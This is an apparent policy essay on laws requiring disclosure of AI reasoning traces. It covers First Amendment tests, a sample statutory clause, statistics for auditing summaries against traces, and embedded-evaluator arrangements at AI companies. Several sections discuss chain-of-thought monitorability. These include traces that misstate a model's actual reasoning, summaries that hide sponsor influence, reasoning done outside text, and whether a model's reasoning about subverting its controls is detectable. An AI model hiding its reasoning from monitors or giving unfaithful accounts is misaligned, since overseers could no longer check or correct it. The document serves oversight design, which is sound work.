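The US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. The most lenient test for required disclosures comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to mention the costs. The government can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts have accepted other purposes too, such as telling shoppers where meat comes from.

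*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows how a transparency law can fall outside that test. California required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and what they did about such content. A federal appeals court held that these reports would reveal the companies' opinions on contested subjects and were not ordinary commercial speech. It therefore applied the strictest test and found that the requirement would probably fail. California later agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

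A company fighting a trace mandate would rely on *X Corp.*, because a trace about immigration or abortion may contain contentious statements that the company chose not to publish. The state could answer that California had asked companies for their own views, whereas a trace is text that a product has already generated for a customer and that the company needn't endorse. Courts also haven't settled whether a model's output is anyone's protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

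The burden on companies matters as well. Florida and Texas passed laws requiring social media companies to give users an individual explanation when the companies removed their posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases over those laws back to the lower courts and told them to consider whether the explanations would unduly burden the companies' expression. Producing an existing trace is less work than writing an explanation, but redacting millions of traces would be expensive. A duty to provide traces on request would be easier to defend than a duty to display them all.

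The parts of a possible law therefore carry different legal risks. Requiring a notice that a lender paid for its placement, or the label "Summary written by another AI model", would easily qualify under *Zauderer*. Requiring a count of reasoning tokens probably would too. A requirement to show raw traces is much less certain to qualify. If a court applied the intermediate test that it uses for many advertising restrictions, the state would need evidence that traces help consumers, and an experiment with 25 people in each group is weak evidence.

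Whether a compulsory label is lawful could depend on its wording. A law that made companies introduce the trace with "This is how the AI reached its answer" would force them to make a statement that is often untrue, and so hard to call "purely factual". "The AI wrote this text before answering" is easier to defend because it is true even when the trace is unfaithful.

A state could also expect federal opposition. EPIC describes Colorado's original law as a prime target for the Trump administration. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed officials to identify state AI laws that might compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, and a trace mandate would be an obvious candidate.

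### Answers that decide nothing in law

Most chatbot answers fall outside the laws on explanations because they don't decide anything. Colorado's law explicitly excludes technology that answers consumers' questions or makes recommendations in ordinary language, as long as nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid that use. The law also excludes "differentiated product recommendations" from its definition of a consequential decision. The borrower's chatbot could qualify for both exclusions.

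The table compares what a borrower gets if a lender's AI refuses them a loan with what they get if a chatbot steers them to an expensive loan.

| Law | If a lender's AI refuses the loan | If a chatbot recommends an expensive loan |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | An explanation, if the decision was solely automated | No explanation; perhaps a copy of trace lines about the borrower |
| EU AI Act | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, once the duties apply | Notice that it is an AI |
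| Colorado, from January 2027 | A plain-language description, data correction and possibly human review | Notice that it is an AI |
| US deception law | Protection against misleading claims | Protection against misleading claims, including hidden sponsorship |

The distinction makes sense for most questions, since nobody needs a statement of reasons for a recipe. It works badly when the advice determines whether a decision takes place. If the chatbot assumes that a bank would refuse the borrower, they may never apply to one. Then no bank makes a decision it would have to explain, and the borrower pays 390 percent a year because of an assumption they didn't see.

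Legislators could deal with some of this without mentioning traces by extending the duty to disclose important inferences so that it covers personal advice about loans, health or legal problems as well as decisions. Colorado's draft rule already contains suitable language, and the disclosure to the borrower could be a single sentence. The company would still need a reliable way to find out what its model had assumed, and for ordinary advice neither the trace nor a later explanation from the model is yet guaranteed to reveal those assumptions.

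## Drafting a rule and checking compliance

Requiring a chatbot to disclose what it assumed about the borrower would achieve little unless someone could check the disclosure against the reasoning trace. Proposals differ mainly over who should have access to the trace. *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving different versions to the public, businesses and researchers. Davies and Bearman would give raw traces only to qualified outsiders. The table compares these two approaches with four others.

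| Option | What the borrower gets | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate labels, with no duty to show anything | A true description of any text the company chooses to show | The company can show nothing |
| Summary on request | A short account of the reasoning | The borrower can't check it |
| Raw trace on request | The full text behind the recommendation | Few borrowers will ask for it, and copiers will |
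| Different access for the public, businesses and researchers | A simplified trace | Someone has to decide who counts as a researcher |
| Raw traces for auditors, with published indicators | Nothing directly | The indicators concern dangerous behavior, not advice |
| Traces kept for disputes | Evidence for a complaint | It comes too late to prevent the loan |

### The case for each option

A legislator who doubts that traces help users, and worries that publishing them would lead companies to sanitize them, should prefer labels alone. Labels cost almost nothing and are the safest choice under the First Amendment. The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to this position, though it didn't propose labels and instead asked developers to publish tests of how monitorable their models are, rather than the traces. It also described its recommendations as one consideration among many.

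Requiring AI products to summarize their reasoning on request would mainly help people who use apps built on another company's model, because the developers of those apps may never have turned summaries on. Nobody seems to have proposed this as a law. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could comply quickly because they already offer developers summaries on request, and rivals would gain nothing they can't already buy.

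The borrower can check a summary only against the raw trace, and even rare checks would deter misleading summaries. Willison and O'Shei have objected to paying for hidden reasoning, though neither drafted a statute.

Chen and colleagues sensibly propose different access for different groups, because people differ in what they can do with a trace. Academics would get raw traces if they removed personal data and agreed not to redistribute or sell the text. One academic with this access might find a fault that affects millions of people who would never read a trace themselves. Businesses would buy licenses priced by risk, volume and company size, and could be fined up to twice their license fee if they misused the traces. The public would get a short numbered account in plain language, with an option to see more detail.

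The public version has serious problems, though. It would carry a bold warning not to rely on the reasoning for medical, financial or legal decisions without consulting an expert, and the borrower's loan is a financial decision. Developers would also have to flag "ambiguous or biased logic for revision", so the borrower might receive an account with the biased step removed. Companies would object to the academic version because Chen and colleagues list building smaller models among its uses. Asimov's Addendum proposes a similar scheme but would give full traces to businesses that use AI in critical work.

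A duty to keep traces is the least intrusive option, since nobody reads them until there is a dispute. It has no obvious advocate, although Asimov's Addendum says regulators of high-risk systems should have auditable records. Text takes up little space, though Chen and colleagues count storage among the costs of disclosure. At about six bytes a word, a billion traces of 1,500 words would fill nine terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Keeping those traces secure and finding the right one would cost more.

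### Raw traces for auditors and published indicators

Davies and Oliver Guest presented the first version of the auditor proposal in July 2026 at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. That version combined outside access to raw traces with four indicators for developers to publish. Davies and Bearman updated the proposal in November by adding access to details of the model's design, because a model may keep writing a trace that it no longer needs.

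| Indicator | What the developer would publish |
|---|---|
| Naturalness | An average score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the trace |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests of whether the trace reflects the model's actual reasoning |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviors that the monitoring system misses |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the trace than with actions alone |

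Faithfulness needs several tests because traces can mislead in different ways. Planted hints reveal justifications the model made up after settling on an answer. Deleting or changing steps shows whether the model needed them. If the model does worse when the trace is reworded without changing its meaning, the exact words carried hidden information. Uplift is simpler to measure, and was 35 percentage points in OpenAI's early experiment on cheating.

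Davies and Bearman then examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three earned full marks for uplift and partial marks for every other indicator, including outside access. Davies and Bearman conclude that the full set is feasible because at least one company has reported each indicator, but their marks support this only for uplift, the one indicator that any company has fully reported.

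They chose the indicators from 21 candidates. One author scored the candidates and another reviewed them, and then they consulted about ten researchers. On the researchers' advice, they let companies choose their own tests, partly to make the results harder to game. Letting companies choose is risky in a legal standard because the counting method alone can change a score dramatically, as Young's study showed. A regulator could reduce both this risk and gaming by choosing the tests itself and changing them regularly.

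In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, one of the researchers behind the joint 2025 warning on monitorability said that most policies in this area involve complex trade-offs, but that developing measures of monitorability and using them in training and release decisions seemed "robustly good". However, none of the four indicators compares a summary with its trace, so a consumer law would need a fifth, the summary error rate.

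### A sample clause

The options can be combined. This invented clause takes labels, raw traces on request, retention and audits from them:

> 1. This section covers conversations in which an AI product advises a member of the public on credit, insurance, housing, employment, health or legal rights, or acts for them in such a matter. The company that offers the product must comply, and the company that supplies the model must help it do so.
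> 2. A reasoning trace is all text that a model generates while working on a user's request, apart from the answer. It includes plans, notes and messages between models, whatever the company calls them.
> 3. A company that displays a summary of a reasoning trace must label it: "Summary written by another AI model. It may leave out what decided the answer."
> 4. The company must keep the unaltered trace and any summary for 180 days or until the user deletes the conversation, whichever is sooner. If the user complains, it must keep both until the dispute ends. It must give users their own trace within two working days of a request.
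> 5. The company may remove from the user's copy only other people's private data, instructions for causing serious harm, and a business's confidential instructions. It may not remove an instruction to favor a product or company. It must mark each removal with the number of words removed and the reason.
> 6. No company may train or instruct a model to leave out of its trace anything that influenced its answer or actions. A company is not liable solely because of the wording of a trace.
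> 7. If a model can do substantial reasoning without writing text, the company must tell users so and report the extent of that reasoning to the regulator before release.
> 8. The regulator may draw random samples of traces and summaries, and appoint independent reviewers to compare them in confidence.

The clause's first paragraph lists subjects instead of products because a general chatbot answers questions about both loans and recipes. It leaves out programming, where companies have the best evidence that traces help others copy their models. A company can't always tell whether a conversation is about credit, so it could keep every trace and refuse a request for one only when the subject plainly falls outside the list. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no duties under the clause.

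The definition of a trace is broad so that companies can't avoid the rule by calling the text "planning". It covers search queries, which were the most revealing part of Grok 4's trace. It doesn't cover web pages the model read, so a reviewer would have to find the lender's fee page separately.

If traces were kept for 180 days, a borrower could renew a two-week loan twelve times before noticing the cost and still have the trace as evidence. A shorter period would expose less private data to theft. Letting users delete traces would also protect their privacy, but a borrower who deleted a trace would not have it as evidence later.

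The fifth paragraph has no exception for embarrassing text or for sponsors' instructions.

The sixth paragraph bans rewards for omission but allows them for fuller reporting, and it covers app developers' instructions as well as training. Violations in training would be the hardest to find. The rule could also require companies to report accidental grading promptly and reduce the penalty for those that do. Otherwise a company that discovers a mistake, as OpenAI did, has a reason to hide it.

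The clause is weakest for models that reason outside text. In *on keeping chains of thought monitorable*, one of the researchers behind the policy paper by Delaney, Guest and Araujo says models' internal states are very hard to interpret so far. Companies can't reliably translate such reasoning into text, and a law that required them to do so might produce invented explanations. The clause therefore requires only a notice and a report.

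Davies and Bearman describe a proposal by Shah and Dragan that goes further. Developers would have to show that any move away from written reasoning leaves the model just as easy to monitor. That rule would govern how companies design models, so it belongs in a law on the most capable models rather than one on consumer advice. Even the report could meet resistance, since Anthropic has warned that information about model designs carries "a high risk of inadvertent leaks".

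### Checking summaries against traces

Regulators would have to develop this kind of audit largely from scratch. When OpenAI's o3 was new, Asimov's Addendum noted that no tools existed to assess whether summaries were faithful to the full trace. A basic audit needs no special tools, however:

1. The regulator draws 300 conversations at random from a complete list of those the clause covers. The company has no say in which ones.
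2. The company supplies the summary and the raw trace for each, with names removed. A coded fingerprint, recorded when the model finished writing, shows whether anyone has altered the trace since.
3. Two reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements compare each pair separately. They record omissions, additions and contradictions that could change what the user does. A third reviewer settles disagreements.
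4. The regulator publishes the number of errors of each type, but none of the text.

Suppose the reviewers check 300 pairs and find no errors. If 1 percent of all summaries contained an error, the chance of drawing 300 clean pairs would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 4.9 percent. The regulator can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of pairs gives approximately the same upper limit.

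A few errors change the result considerably. The third column of the table gives the highest error rate the regulator could not rule out with 95 percent confidence. The last column gives the total number of pairs needed to show a rate below 1 percent despite that many errors.

| Errors in 300 pairs | Rate in the sample | Upper limit on the true rate | Pairs needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
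| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 773 |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% | 1,049 |

A law that required zero errors in 300 pairs would be too strict, because it would fail many compliant companies. A company with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, well within a 1 percent limit, would fail about 78 percent of the time. To show with similar confidence that the rate was above 1 percent, the regulator would need at least seven errors in 300. One to six errors would leave the question open, and the regulator should then draw more pairs. It should set the rules for adding pairs in advance, because adding them until the result looks right makes the 95 percent figure meaningless.

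Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch only four in five, a clean sample of 300 shows that the rate is below about 1.2 percent, not 1 percent. The regulator can measure the catch rate by slipping in summaries with known errors and counting how many the reviewers find.

The regulator should also draw a separate sample of 300 conversations for loans and for each other subject it worries about. If one covered conversation in 100 concerns a payday loan, a general sample of 300 will contain about three, so a summarizer that always hid a loan's sponsor could pass with few errors.

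The work is manageable. At 15 minutes a pair, two reviewers would need a combined 150 hours for traces of ordinary length. A model could screen many more pairs and pass the suspicious ones to human reviewers, if the regulator first checked the model's judgments against the reviewers' judgments.

This audit measures only how faithful the summaries are to the traces. The regulator would also need planted-hint tests, with sponsorships as the hints, to find out whether the traces themselves leave out sponsors.

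### Confidential access in practice

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, which gives legislators a recent example of confidential access. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had already supplied raw traces for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), says Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so evaluators examine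 it and share their conclusions. Anthropic also thinks evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

The limits became clear on November 5, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

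A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can read raw traces from a few models. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.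 It can appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project that places six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether a model's reasoning about subverting its controls would be detectable. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms. Apollo will see records of changes to training, the kind of evidence a regulator would need to enforce the ban in the sample clause. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

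Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

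A summary audit could avoid some of these disputes. Its reviewers need only matched pairs of texts, not access to Slack or interviews with employees. Its main result is a number, such as three errors in 300, which wouldn't help a rival, so a law could bar the company from redacting it. The law could also set the terms that companies now set for themselves. The company could object to a reviewer over security or a conflict of interest, but the regulator would make the decision and receive the full findings.

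### Signs that a rule is failing

A regulator should start measuring traces and summaries before the rule takes effect, or it will have nothing to compare later figures with. Each of these warning signs can also have an innocent cause.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Traces get shorter | The model needs fewer steps | Compare the words supplied with the reasoning tokens billed |
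| Summaries become uniform | Users ask similar questions | Ask readers to match summaries with traces |
| Redactions increase | More conversations involve private records | Review a sample of the removed passages |
| More traces are empty | Users ask simpler questions | Repeat a fixed set of questions every quarter |
| Fewer users request traces | The summaries satisfy them | Make test requests and time the replies |

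Suppose a typical loan question uses 2,000 reasoning tokens, or about 1,500 words. If the company still bills for 2,000 tokens a year later but supplies only 500 words, it is withholding text. If both figures have fallen by two-thirds, the model is writing less, perhaps because it has become more efficient or now does more of its reasoning outside text.

To test for vague summaries, the regulator could give readers one summary and five traces from similar conversations and ask which trace it describes. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. If readers are right only 25 percent of the time, the summaries contain almost no information about the individual conversation, even if every statement in them is true.

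The most worrying sign would be that mentions of sponsors disappear from traces while the chatbot still recommends sponsored loans just as often.

### A field trial before a mandate

Before requiring traces, a legislature can test how they affect users of a real consumer product. A trial could randomly assign volunteers to four versions of the same chatbot. The first would show only the answer, the second would add a labeled summary of the reasoning, and the third would also offer the raw trace on request. The fourth would show no reasoning but would link to the lender's fee page and prompt the user to check what period the fee covers. If the fourth version worked best, the legislature should require that design instead of traces.

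The trial should run for several months, because volunteers may stop reading the traces over time. It should record which answers they accept and how often they open a source. Researchers would need questions with checkable answers, such as the yearly cost of a loan, and would have to correct any wrong answers before volunteers acted on them.

Sample size matters more in this trial than it did in the laboratory. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 45 percent in how often users accept wrong answers, each group would need about 1,560 independent judgments of wrong answers. If the chatbot is wrong one time in twenty, that means about 31,000 answers per group. If only one user in twenty opens the trace, the five-point fall shrinks to a quarter of a point across the whole group, and detecting it would take about 12.5 million answers per group. Only a large AI company could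 run a trial of that size, so the legislature would need a company's cooperation or the legal power to compel it. A smaller trial could still show whether traces help the people who read them.

The legislature should decide in advance what result would justify a mandate, for example a fall of at least three percentage points in how often users accept wrong answers, with no comparable rise in how often they reject right ones. It could then apply the rule to some products first and compare their traces with those of products not yet covered. Having the rule expire after perhaps three years would force the legislature to review the results, and by then the models may work quite differently.
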